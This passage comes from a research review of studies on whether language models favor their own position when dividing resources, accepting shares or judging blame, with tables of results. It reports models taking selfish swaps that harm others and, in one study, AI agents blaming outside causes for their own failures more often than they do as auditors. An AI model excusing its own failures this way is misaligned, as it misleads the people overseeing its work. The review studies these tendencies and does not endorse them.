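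*y* ≥ 100α / (1 + 2α).

With α = 0.5, the minimum acceptable offer is 25. If the same player has β = 0.6, they prefer an equal split when they are ahead, so they offer 50 as proposer. This 25-point gap follows from the rules, because the responder chooses between a bad split and nothing, while the proposer can choose any split. A purely selfish player can have an even wider gap, since they would accept 1 rather than get nothing but would offer 50 if they expected others to reject anything lower.

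A gap in the other direction is more likely to reflect self-favoring. A player who offers 20 but rejects anything below 40 demands more from others than they are willing to give. They might still have an innocent reason, such as believing that other people will settle for less.

The table compares offers and minimums for Araujo and Uhlig's six models, as percentages of the pot. The averages cover all scenarios, but the researchers discarded unusable answers, so the mix of scenarios differs slightly between the two roles. The last two columns are easier to compare because they give regression estimates for the same case, a $10 pot with the model playing for itself against another AI.

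| Model | Average offer | Average minimum | Offer, AI against AI | Minimum, AI against AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 | 68 | 23 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 | 57 | 46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 | 92 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 33.1 | 16.5 | 54 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 | 50 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 | 9 | 0 |

All six models offer more as proposers than they demand as responders, both on average and when two AIs play. The game's rules can explain a gap in this direction, so these figures show no sign of self-favoring.

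The averages hide a suspicious gap in one scenario. When DeepSeek advised a user who was playing against an AI, it recommended offering about 10%. When it was itself an AI responding to a human proposer, it required roughly 20%. By Araujo and Uhlig's calculation, a copy of DeepSeek would reject the offers it recommended, and the user would get nothing. Both answers favor the side DeepSeek was on, as we would expect from a self-favoring model. But DeepSeek may also have wrongly predicted that an AI like itself would accept any offer. Researchers could rule this out by stating in the prompt how likely each offer is to be accepted.

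Gu found that all five consumer chatbots set higher minimums when they acted for a human, by 11 to 26 percentage points. They also offered 4 to 25 points more when the responder was human. Gu argues that loyalty to the user cannot explain the whole pattern, because it persists when the model isn't serving anyone, and suggests that the models have learned to act as if they were human. A general bias toward human responders would also fit both results. A higher minimum also makes the human more likely to end up with nothing, so it is not always a favor. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* covers the separate question of whether people think a model should reject low offers for them.

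### Accepting and rejecting actual offers

The lowest offer a model says it would accept may differ from what it accepts when given a real offer. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, therefore gave twelve open-weight models fixed offers from 10 to 50 out of 100, with 20 games at each amount. As proposers, the models offered between 20% and 60% on average, and seven of the twelve were within three percentage points of half. The table shows seven models for which the paper describes both roles.

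| Model | Average offer (%) | Behavior as responder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | Starts accepting at around 33 |
| Mistral-7B | 51 | Starts accepting at around 50 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | Starts accepting at around 25 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 50 | Rejects nearly every offer |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40 | Starts accepting at around 33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 | Accepts every offer |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | Rejects nearly every offer |

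Gemma 2 offers 22% as proposer but rejects much better offers as responder, including equal splits. It probably failed to follow the game rather than applied a double standard, because no ordinary idea of fairness requires rejecting an equal split, and doing so leaves Gemma 2 with nothing. Qwen1.5-7B probably failed to follow the game too, since it offers half and then rejects offers of half.

Bin Tareaf also ran a version in which the responder receives 40 points for rejecting, so a responder maximizing its points should reject any offer below 40. Of the twelve models, only a small version of DeepSeek-R1 did this reliably, and it was also the only one trained specifically to reason. Qwen3-8B still accepted every offer. Its behavior in the ordinary game matches Spock mode, but a model that accepts 10 points when it could have 40 isn't maximizing its payoff. A low minimum can therefore come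 from a tendency to accept any offer. Most of these models are small and some are old, so the exact thresholds matter less than the method, which can reveal such tendencies in newer models too.

Attempts to infer a model's preferences from its play in both roles have a similar problem. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) found that Gemma-7B accepted almost any positive offer. When the players were given male or female identities, the model's own offers averaged 46–48%. The paper estimated its aversion to being behind (α) at 0.454 and its aversion to being ahead (β) at 0.542, which would mean that it dislikes being ahead more. People usually dislike being behind more, so this looks like the reverse of self-favoring.

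Both estimates are doubtful, though. Corazzini and colleagues estimated β from ultimatum offers, but a selfish proposer with a β of 0 might also offer nearly half to avoid rejection. Dictator gifts would be a better basis. Their estimate of α looks too high, because a player who accepts 1 out of 10 must have an α of 0.125 or less. A lower α would strengthen their conclusion, but the estimate of β would still be unreliable.

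Some evidence suggests that the offers a model makes and the minimums it will accept share an internal cause. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* reports that a single adjustment to Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity shifted both.

### Agents told to be greedy, fair or selfless

Most of the experiments so far don't tell the model what attitude to take. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) instead told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless, which they call its prosocial belief. They ran 2,700 games between copies of six models, covering all nine pairings of beliefs. The players divided $10. A rejection led to a new offer, and both players got nothing only if they failed to agree within five rounds, so an early rejection was much less costly than in the standard game.

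Before each move, the player chose a labeled strategy, such as proposing greedily or accepting a fair offer. The strategy chosen for the opening proposal usually matched the player's assigned belief. Greedy players chose a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 games, fair players chose a fair one in 848 of 900, and selfless players chose a generous one in 740 of 899. In October 2026, Yadav and colleagues corrected a related analysis, which had included combinations of belief and strategy that never occurred. In the corrected results, players who acted in line with their assigned belief nearly always came closer to the behavior the researchers expected of a person with that belief.

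The amounts fit the beliefs less well. The researchers expected greedy proposers to keep at least 70% of the money, but on average these proposers kept 60–64%. Yadav and colleagues suggest that training for cooperation holds the models back. Some of the shortfall could come from bargaining, since a proposer who opens at 70% may have to concede after a rejection. But greedy players' opening proposals also missed their target by more than fair players' did. The targets are rough, though, and the fair players' target, an equal split, is easy to hit.

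When both players were told to be fair, they always reached a deal, almost always in the first round, and split the money equally, so neither role had an advantage. Two greedy players still agreed in about 94% of games.

The study also tested theory of mind, or reasoning about what a player believes, wants and intends. Proposers who reasoned about the other player came closer to the expected behavior than those who thought step by step, but proposers with no reasoning instructions came almost as close. Most of the differences between reasoning methods disappeared when the researchers accounted for dependence between games. The effects of the assigned beliefs largely remained, so telling a model to be greedy or fair had a more dependable effect than telling it how to think about its opponent.

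## What changes when the allocator is also a recipient

A model can be asked to divide the same goods among the same people twice, first as a bystander and then as one of the recipients. This is a more direct test than the ultimatum game, in which proposers and responders make different kinds of choices. Hosseini and Khanna ran it on four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. Making the model a recipient changed many of the allocations, but it left the model worse off about as often as better off. Some of the changes may come from the wording of the prompts or the order in which they list people and goods.

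### One problem and four standards

In problem 6 of the student questionnaire from Herreiner and Puppe's *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly* (2007), the allocator divides four goods among three people. Each good goes to one person or to nobody, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible allocations. The table shows what each good is worth to each person.

| | Good A | Good B | Good C | Good D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
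| Person 1 | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Person 2 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

The value of a set of goods is the sum of the values of the goods in it. As before, an allocation is equitable if it minimizes the gap between people, envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's goods, and maximin if the worst-off person gets as much as possible. It is *welfare-maximizing* if the total value is as high as possible, which happens when each good goes to the person who values it most.

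The next table shows the students' four most common answers to problem 6, along with their answers to problem 9, which is almost the same except that the student is person 2. Problem 9 also has slightly different values and lists the people and goods in another order, so the table uses the labels and values of problem 6 for both.

| Person 1 gets | Person 2 gets | Person 3 gets | Values | Standards met | Student is a bystander (%) | Student is person 2 (%) |
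|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | A, B | C | 45, 45, 45 | Equitable | 32.6 | 30.0 |
| A | B, C | D | 48, 60, 52 | Envy-free, maximin | 28.1 | 34.1 |
| A | C | D | 48, 40, 52 | Envy-free | 18.4 | 17.6 |
| A | B | C, D | 48, 20, 97 | Welfare-maximizing | 7.9 | 5.0 |

The equal allocation is not envy-free, because person 1 has a good worth 45 but values person 2's goods at 52. It is also wasteful, since the allocation below it gives all three people more. The third allocation throws away good B, so person 2 loses 20 units and the others lose almost nothing.

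### People in both positions

Herreiner and Puppe collected the answers from 267 economics and law students at the University of Bonn in 2001. As person 2, the students chose the allocation worth 60 to them somewhat more often than they had as bystanders, and the equal one somewhat less often. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). Across the five most common answers to each problem, person 2 received an average value of 46.3 when students answered as bystanders and 47.6 when they answered as person 2.

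Two other problems included a little money, which the allocator could use either to even out the values or to compensate a person who envied somebody. Among students who chose the most popular division of the goods, 15.2% of bystanders gave all the money to the envious person, and 11.6% of those in the envious person's role gave it all to themselves.

These results don't show that people are impartial in general. Students earned nothing for choosing a larger share. Those in the recipient's position also had instructions to pick a proposal the others would accept, and to assume that it needed everyone's agreement. A selfish student therefore had a reason to ask for less, like a proposer in the ultimatum game. Croson and Konow's students, who divided real cash and needed nobody's consent, did favor themselves.

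### How models divide goods as bystanders

The effect of making a model a recipient is easier to interpret if we know how it divides goods when it has no stake. In problem 6, GPT-4o proposed the equal allocation once in 100 answers, and the other three models never did. But when Hosseini and Khanna listed four allocations and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude picked the equal one more than 80% of the time. These two models seem to judge the equal allocation fair when it is listed, but they rarely propose it themselves.

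The models' explanations suggest why. They usually hand out the goods one at a time to people who value them highly, and this procedure rarely ends in equal values. They also make mistakes along the way, as GPT-4o did in one answer to problem 2, which has these values:

| | Good A | Good B | Good C | Good D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 47 | 45 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 45 | 5 | 48 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 23 | 25 | 32 | 20 |

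GPT-4o gave B to person 1, C to person 2 and D to person 3. Its next step was to give the remaining good, A, to whoever had the lowest total. That was person 3, with 20, but GPT-4o gave A to person 1, who had 47. Because of this error, person 3 received 23 fewer units, a larger difference than many of the role effects described below.

Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, tested bystander models on a much larger scale, with tens of thousands of problems. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to allocate the goods "fairly" without defining the word. On average, the models achieved 92–94% of the highest possible total value but scored only 17–36% on a relaxed version of envy-freeness.

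The relaxed version lets each person ignore one good when comparing their own set with someone else's. The score is the largest fraction α for which everyone values their own goods at least α times as much as any other person's remaining goods. For example, the welfare-maximizing allocation in problem 2 gives A and C to person 2 and only D to person 3. If person 3 ignores C, they compare their own 20 with the 23 they would get from A, so the score is 20/23, or about 87%. The standard is lenient, since the allocation scores this high even though person 2 ends up with 93 and person 3 with 20. Average scores of 17–36% mean that many allocations were far more lopsided.

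A standard algorithm, which maximizes the product of everyone's values, scored 100% on the same fairness measure and still reached 86% of the highest total. The models therefore gave up a lot of fairness for a modest gain in total value.

Two features of the experiment probably made the models look less fair. In most of the artificial problems, some people's values added up to much more than others', so maximizing total value meant giving most of the goods to whoever had the biggest numbers. The models were fairer on real problems from Spliddit, a website for dividing goods, where each person's values add up to 1,000. Cookson and colleagues also told the models to answer without reasoning, which may favor the simple rule of giving each good to the person who values it most. Hosseini and Khanna found that allocations of this kind became more common when they required a fixed output format.

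The models divided heirlooms among siblings and machines among teams much as they divided unnamed objects among unnamed people. Defining the relaxed standard and asking the models to meet it raised their fairness scores, but the scores still fell as the gap between people's totals grew. When Cookson and colleagues presented the same task as a mathematical puzzle with no mention of fairness or goods, GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores stopped falling, but Claude's continued to fall.

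When there were as many goods as people, the models were more likely to give each person one good, even when this somewhat reduced the total value. Many of the answers in the role test fit one of two simple rules, either giving each person one good or giving each good to whoever values it most.

### Giving the model a recipient's position

In problems 2 and 6, Hosseini and Khanna first made the model a bystander, then person 2, then person 3. The first number in each table cell is what that person gets when the model is a bystander, and the second is what they get when the model is that person. Both numbers come from the model's most common answer out of 100.

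| Model | Problem 2, person 2 | Problem 2, person 3 | Problem 6, person 2 | Problem 6, person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 → 48 | 43 → 52 | 60 → 20 | 52 → 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48 → 48 | 43 → 23 | 60 → 40 | 52 → 54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93 → 48 | 20 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 52 → 97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93 → 93 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 97 → 97 |

The role versions of problem 6 are based on problem 9, whose values are slightly different, so the changes from 52 to 54 are not evidence that the role had an effect. Of the 16 comparisons, three show a gain for the model's position, four show a loss, and nine show no real change. Hosseini and Khanna report at least one gain for every model, but Llama's most common answers show none, and Claude's only gain is a change from 52 to 54.

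GPT-4o's gain in problem 2 looks like self-favoring. As a bystander, it usually gives C to person 2 and both A and D to person 3, for values of 47, 48 and 43. As person 3, it swaps A for C with person 2, which raises its own value by 9 and lowers person 2's by 3. But the new allocation is also easy to defend, because it has a higher total and is a maximin allocation, with the worst-off person getting 45 instead of 43. Unlike the old allocation, though, it isn't envy-free. GPT-4o may have switched to a standard of fairness that suited its position, as some people do.

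Claude's loss in problem 6 benefits nobody. As a bystander, Claude usually gives goods B and C to person 2. As person 2, it keeps C and throws B away, which lowers its own value from 60 to 40 and leaves the others' shares unchanged. A generous allocator would have given B to person 1, who values it at 4. Claude seems to be applying the "one good each" rule, which also explains its loss as person 3 in problem 2.

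GPT-4o's loss in problem 6 is different because it helps somebody. As person 2, GPT-4o gives up good C, which is worth 40 to it and 45 to person 3. Hosseini and Khanna found that person 2's value fell overall when the model was assigned that role, and they interpret this as benevolence. Benevolence could explain GPT-4o's answer, but it describes Claude's poorly.

Llama behaves like the imaginary model that always gave department A more. In problem 6, it gives person 3 goods worth 97 and person 2 goods worth 20, whether it is acting as person 3, person 2 or a bystander. Its choice as person 3 looks greedy, but it isn't evidence that Llama favors its assigned role.

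### Comparing the two positions directly

The bystander prompt differs from the role prompts in more than the model's position, so the next table compares the two roles with each other, using the same most common answers. Each number is the amount a position gets when the model holds it, minus the amount it gets when the model holds the other position.

| Model | Problem 2, person 2 | Problem 2, person 3 | Problem 6, person 2 | Problem 6, person 3 |
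|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3 | +9 | −40 | −43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +3 | +5 | +20 | +43 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In problem 6, Claude throws good B away whether it is person 2 or person 3. Person 2 gets 40 both times, so Claude's choice as person 2 is not evidence of self-sacrifice. Claude's answer changed when it became a recipient, but it didn't depend on which recipient it was.

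Gemini is now the only model that favors its own position throughout. In problem 6, it gives everyone one good when it is person 2, and gives each good to whoever values it most when it is person 3. Each rule gives Gemini more in that position than the other rule would. But Gemini didn't take as much as it could, because as person 2 it could have kept B and C, worth 60 in total. Its small gain in problem 2 is even odder. As person 3, it keeps B, worth 25, and throws D away, although keeping both would have given all three people exactly 45.

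These numbers are based on each model's most common answer, so they are much more reliable when the model gave that answer often. Gemini's reversal in problem 6 is reliable, since it gave the same answer all 100 times as person 2 and a different one 59 times as person 3. GPT-4o's apparent self-sacrifice in the same problem is not reliable. As person 2, it gave the answer that leaves it with 20 only 35 times. As person 3, its most common answer came up only 32 times, so the answer it gave most often as person 2 could have been almost as common. A difference of a few answers could therefore explain the −40 and −43.

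The evidence for GPT-4o's gain in problem 2 is stronger. As person 3, it chose the allocation worth 52 to person 3 in 38 answers. As person 2, it chose that allocation at most 20 times, since even its most common answer, a different allocation, came up only 20 times. The average effect could still be well below 9 units, because most of its answers in both roles were other allocations.

### Effects of wording and order

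The role prompt that Hosseini and Khanna print, for problem 9, uses the wording from the students' questionnaire. It asks for an allocation that is fair and "acceptable to the other participants", and says that everyone must agree. The bystander prompt doesn't mention acceptability or agreement. This difference could matter, because in a separate test, bystander models moved toward maximizing the total when asked for an allocation acceptable to all instead of the fairest one. GPT-4o's most common answer as person 2 in problem 6 is the allocation with the highest total. If both role prompts have the same extra wording, it cannot explain a difference between the two roles, but it may explain why both differ from the bystander version.

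The order of the information is harder to rule out. The printed role prompt lists the model's own values first, so moving the model to another position may also move that position up the list. Hosseini and Khanna tested order separately by shuffling the people, the goods or both while keeping the model a bystander. These are some of the largest changes in how often a model gave its usual answer:

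| Model and problem | What they shuffled | Original order (%) | New order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, problem 2 | People | 77 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B, problem 2 | Goods | 62 | 11 |
| Llama 3 70B, problem 6 | Both | 69 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, problem 2 | Goods | 29 | 52 |

Shuffling the people made Claude almost abandon its usual answer to problem 2, so order could also explain its 20-unit loss as person 3 in that problem. Order is a weaker explanation for the two gains that looked most like self-favoring. Shuffling the people changed the frequency of Gemini's usual answer to problem 6 by one percentage point and of GPT-4o's usual answer to problem 2 by two. But Hosseini and Khanna tried only one new order of each kind, and another might have had a larger effect.

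The output format also affects how models allocate. For their main results, Hosseini and Khanna let the model answer freely and then asked it to restate its allocation in a fixed format. When they asked for the fixed format from the start, Claude's most common answer changed in seven of the ten problems and GPT-4o's in three.

Gemini's answers to problem 6 are therefore the best evidence of self-favoring in this test, and GPT-4o's answers to problem 2 are noticeably weaker evidence. Each result comes from one model on one problem, and neither model shows much, if any, reliable self-favoring on the other problem. A better version of the test would control for wording and order and report the average value of each position over all answers.

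It would also need newer models. Current models should make fewer mistakes like GPT-4o's and could check all 256 allocations, so their answers would depend more on which allocation they prefer and less on which ones they can find. Some newer studies cover related questions. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) has a model assign a series of tasks to other agents in 63 cases, and scores it on return on investment and how evenly it spreads the work. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) puts models as recent as GPT-5.6 Terra in a recipient's position, but asks them to judge a share they have already received rather than divide the goods.

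## How an assigned position changes what a model accepts as fair

Han and colleagues gave models a share of some treasure, with no control over how it was divided, and asked whether they accepted it. The newest models were much harder to satisfy than people, and most models took nearly every swap that would give them more, even when someone else lost by it. But the models judged only their own share, never a stranger's, so the study cannot show that their position made them harder to satisfy. Other researchers have changed the model's position while keeping the case the same, but they measured blame and the choice of facts rather than judgments about shares.

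### Four pirates and ten items

Each prompt describes four pirates, one of whom is the model, and ten items such as a diamond, a radio and a rum barrel. Each item has a random value between $1 and $50 for each pirate. The prompt also specifies what the model has received. In one example, the ten items are worth $241 to the model, and it gets a jacket and a rum barrel, together worth $58. The other three shares would be worth $17, $73 and $93 to it.

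The prompt then asks one of two questions. Either the model says whether it finds its share acceptable, or it chooses between keeping its share and swapping with another pirate. Han and colleagues count a decision to keep the share as accepting it. The five versions of the prompt also differ in how much the model knows:

| Version | Shows the other shares | Shows what the shares are worth to the others | Question |
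|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Acceptable? |
| 2 | Yes | No | Acceptable? |
| 3 | Yes | No | Keep or swap? |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Acceptable? |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Keep or swap? |

Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) collected the human answers for *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* from 150 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 30 for each version. Each worker received a flat $1 for judging ten divisions, so the treasure was imaginary for the people too. This makes the comparison fairer than the one between models and people who divided real cash. Han and colleagues paired every worker with a run of each model. In each run, the model answered the same ten questions in the same order, with access to its earlier answers.

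### What models accept

A share is *proportional* if it is worth at least a quarter of what all ten items are worth to its owner. The $58 share falls just short, because a quarter of $241 is $60.25. A weaker standard is the *maximin share*, the most a pirate could be sure of getting by sorting the items into four piles and receiving the worst one. This can be less than a quarter because the items can't be divided.

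The table shows how often people and models accepted their share, across all versions that included each type of division. In the last column, the share meets the maximin standard but is worth less than a quarter.

| | Envy-free division (%) | Proportional division (%) | Maximin share only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81 | 66 | 46 |
| DeepSeek 70B | 82 | 58 | 42 |
| Phi-4 | 97 | 64 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74 | 41 | 12 |
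| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 53 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 55 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 47 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 48 | 0.3 |

When Gemini 2.5 Pro could see only its own share, it behaved as if it had a cutoff at exactly a quarter. It accepted every proportional share and almost none of the smaller ones. People showed little sign of such a cutoff. They accepted 85% of proportional shares and 78% of shares one item short of a quarter, a difference that was not statistically significant.

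Showing the other pirates' shares made some models stricter. For the same three types of share, GPT-5.6 Terra's acceptance rate fell from 33% to 19%. A third of these shares were proportional, meaning worth a quarter or more, so a model that accepted only proportional shares would have a 33% acceptance rate. Once GPT-5.6 Terra could see the other shares, it rejected some proportional ones too, probably because another pirate had something the model valued more. People's acceptance rate rose slightly, from 80% to 86%.

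People also answered the two questions very differently, finding their share acceptable 73% of the time but choosing to keep it only 31% of the time. A person may therefore be content with a share and still want a better one. GPT-5.6 Terra found its share acceptable 30% of the time and chose to keep it 26% of the time, and the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 28% and 26%. When these two models can see everything, they rarely accept any share but the best one available.

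### Selfish, mutual and selfless swaps

In version 5, the model knows what every swap would do to the other pirate. A *selfish* swap benefits the model and harms the other pirate, a *mutual* swap benefits both, and a *selfless* swap benefits the other pirate at the model's expense. Suppose the model has a share worth $50 to it:

| Swap with | Model's value | Other pirate's value | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
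| Pirate 1 | 50 → 70 | 60 → 40 | Selfish |
| Pirate 2 | 50 → 65 | 40 → 55 | Mutual |
| Pirate 3 | 50 → 45 | 30 → 60 | Selfless |

The next table shows how often people and models made each type of swap when it was possible.

| | Selfish (%) | Mutual (%) | Selfless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72 | 48 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99 | 85 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 85 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 99 | 85 | 0 |
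| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 83 | 0 |
| DeepSeek 70B | 79 | 85 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67 | 80 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35 | 85 | 0 |

Four models made significantly more selfish swaps than people did. Han and colleagues name only three of them in their discussion, omitting GPT-5.6 Terra, although its rate in their results is just as high.

A model that always took the share it valued most would make most of the mutual swaps, so the high rate of these swaps is not a sign that models care about the other pirate. Such a model would miss a few, because another swap sometimes gives it a share it values more, as the swap with pirate 1 does in the example. This may be why so many models stopped at 85%.

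DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest exception. It made 85% of the possible mutual swaps but only 35% of the selfish ones, so the other pirate's loss evidently affected its choices. It may have avoided selfish swaps because they harm the other pirate, or because it expected the other pirate to refuse them, since the prompt doesn't specify whether refusal is possible.

The human results also need caution, because people had only 41 chances to make a selfless swap and took seven. Some of those seven could be mistakes, but probably not all, because when people couldn't see the others' values, they swapped for something they valued less in only 8 of 289 possible cases. With so few chances, a score of zero also doesn't prove that a model would never make a selfless swap.

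Hosseini and colleagues conclude that people also swapped mainly out of selfishness, although they held back somewhat when they could see the harm. They took 85% of the swaps that would benefit them when the other pirates' values were hidden, and 72% of the selfish swaps when the values were visible. Seeing the values did not make them significantly more likely to choose mutual swaps.

### A strict rule or self-interest

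Three of the models, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek 70B and Phi-4, write out their reasoning before they answer. Han and colleagues had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, label the main criterion in each of 4,500 answers. When the models were asked about swapping and the division wasn't envy-free, they reasoned only about their own payoff in 65–97% of answers. When they were asked whether their share was acceptable, the most common criterion was usually a fairness standard. If they could see only their own share, they checked whether they had a quarter of the value in 75–100% of answers. If they could see everything, they checked for envy in 56–95%.

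Part of this difference comes from the question itself, since a model asked whether it would like to swap has good reason to compare what it would get. But an agent that negotiates for a user could face either question, and Han and colleagues warn that its designers may unknowingly choose a fairness standard for it.

Overall, Han and colleagues think models act as though they apply a fixed decision rule. The best evidence is that the story makes little difference to some of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted at least 98% of proportional shares and at most 5% of the slightly smaller ones whether the recipients were pirates, siblings, competitors or refugees dividing disaster supplies. Han and colleagues add that an exactly fair division often doesn't exist, so a model that insists on one may block a deal that the people it represents would have accepted.

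A fixed rule and self-interest are hard to tell apart here because they usually lead to the same answer. A pirate who rejects any share that leaves them envying another pirate and a pirate who wants the best share will both turn down $58 when they can see a share worth $93. The same problem affected the labeling. When Han and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 relabel all the answers, it sometimes described an answer as pure self-interest when the answering model had compared its share with everyone else's, which is also how one checks for envy.

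The two explanations predict different answers when the model gets too much. In some divisions, the model received more than half of the total value by its own valuation, leaving the other three pirates with less than a sixth each on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4 accepted all of these shares. A pirate who believed that everyone should get a quarter might have objected. However, the models were asked only whether their own share was acceptable, so a yes doesn't mean that they considered the whole division fair.

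Han and colleagues provide better evidence with a further test, in which they told the models they were either a generous person who cares about others or a selfish person who cares only about themselves. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its share when that was all it could see.

| Size of the model's share | No persona (%) | Generous (%) | Selfish (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 100 | 37 | 100 |
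| Proportional | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| One item short of a quarter | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| Maximin share only | 0 | 35 | 0 |

The generous persona made Gemini 2.5 Pro willing to accept less and reluctant to take more than half. On these questions, its answers with the selfish persona were the same as its ordinary ones. This is consistent with self-interest, but three of the four figures were already at a maximum or minimum, so the selfish persona could not have pushed them further.

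Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern. With no persona, it accepted every proportional share, but as a selfish person it accepted only 3% of them. Its ordinary standard for an acceptable share is therefore much less demanding than the one it applied as a selfish person, even though it made nearly every selfish swap available to it. Across all the models, Han and colleagues found no consistent effect of either persona.

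The study did not test models as impartial observers, which Han and colleagues leave to future work. A simple test would show a model the same four shares without assigning it a position, then ask whether pirate 2 should find their share acceptable. If GPT-5.6 Terra rejected pirate 2's maximin share as often as it rejected its own, its strictness would be impartial.

The bystander models that Cookson and colleagues tested seem to give less weight to envy, since their divisions scored only 8–15% on the strict version of envy-freeness. But the models, problems and task were all different, so this only hints that models judge their own share by a higher standard.

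### Judging the same event from two positions

In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), models read descriptions of distressing situations that differed only in point of view, beginning either "Imagine you are a person who" or "Consider a person who". The models rated the same situation as less unfair when it happened to somebody else. If this carries over to dividing resources, a model would find a small share more unfair when the share is its own.

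In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also judge their own failures more kindly. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 accounts of an AI agent failing at a task, such as writing code or translating, and told it to leave the cause ambiguous. In half of them the agent worked for a person, and in the other half it carried out another agent's plan. Six models then judged each failure twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor, with only the system prompt changed. Each time, the model had to blame either the agent or something outside it, such as vague instructions.

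In the table, "excuses itself" is the percentage of cases in which a model blamed outside causes when it was the agent but blamed the agent when it was the auditor. "Reverse" is the percentage in which it did the opposite.

| Model | Working for a person: excuses itself | Reverse | Working for an agent: excuses itself | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 23 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
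| GPT-5 mini | 17 | 1 | 23 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 3 | 25 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Every model changed its verdict far more often in favor of the position it held than against it. Random variation would produce about as many changes in each direction, so this is a clear role effect, and it resembles self-favoring. In the cases with two agents, GPT-5.1 blamed outside causes 20 percentage points more often as the agent than as the auditor.

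GPT-5.1 was much more consistent when the agent worked for a person, but mainly because it blamed the agent from both positions in 94% of cases. The imaginary model that always gives department A more is consistent in the same way.

The test doesn't show which of the two roles distorts the verdict. An auditor's job is to find faults, so the auditor role may make a model too harsh, and the agent role may not make it lenient. Answers from a model with no role would help separate the two effects. Blame can also affect how agents divide resources, such as a shared bonus or the cost of a mistake, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

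### Which facts a role brings forward

A model can also influence a division that someone else makes. If it summarizes department A's case for a larger budget, the person who sets the budget sees only the facts it kept. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) studied this kind of selection by having OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half of them criminal cases and half private disputes. The models summarized each decision with no role, as a judge, and as a lawyer for each side.

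Besides assigning a role, the prompts told the judge to be impartial and the prosecutor to consider evidence both for and against the accused, as Swiss law requires. They told defense lawyers and lawyers in private disputes to present the arguments that would help their client and rebut the other side. So when a model assigned the role of defense lawyer writes a one-sided summary, it is partly following instructions.

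Cho and colleagues measured the slant using two other models, GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Each model labeled the facts and legal reasoning in a decision as good or bad for one side, then checked whether the summary included each point. The score is the percentage of favorable points included minus the percentage of unfavorable points included. The table gives the scores for criminal cases, where a higher score is better for the defense. The first number in each cell is based on GPT-4o's labels and the second on DeepSeek's.

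| Role | Facts | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.7 / 4.8 | −4.4 / −6.1 |
| Judge | 2.6 / 3.0 | −7.1 / −9.7 |
| Prosecutor | 0.1 / 1.9 | −9.3 / −10.5 |
| Defense lawyer | 1.2 / 4.1 | −2.5 / −3.6 |

The summaries the model wrote as a defense lawyer favored the defense more than those it wrote as a prosecutor, by one or two points on facts and about seven on legal reasoning. But the summaries it wrote with no role included a mix of facts even more favorable to the defense, so the defense role didn't tilt the facts toward the client.

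Comparing the judge with the prosecutor is a better test of the role itself, because neither prompt asked the model to take a side. The prosecutor's summaries were one to three points worse for the defense on every measure, a small difference compared with the variation between combinations of models.

The private disputes come closest to isolating the effect of the assigned role, because the two lawyers' prompts differed only in whom the lawyer represented. The plaintiff's lawyer included a mix of facts that was about two points more favorable to the plaintiff than the mix the defendant's lawyer included. Their legal reasoning differed very slightly in the same direction when GPT-4o labeled it, but in the opposite direction when DeepSeek did.

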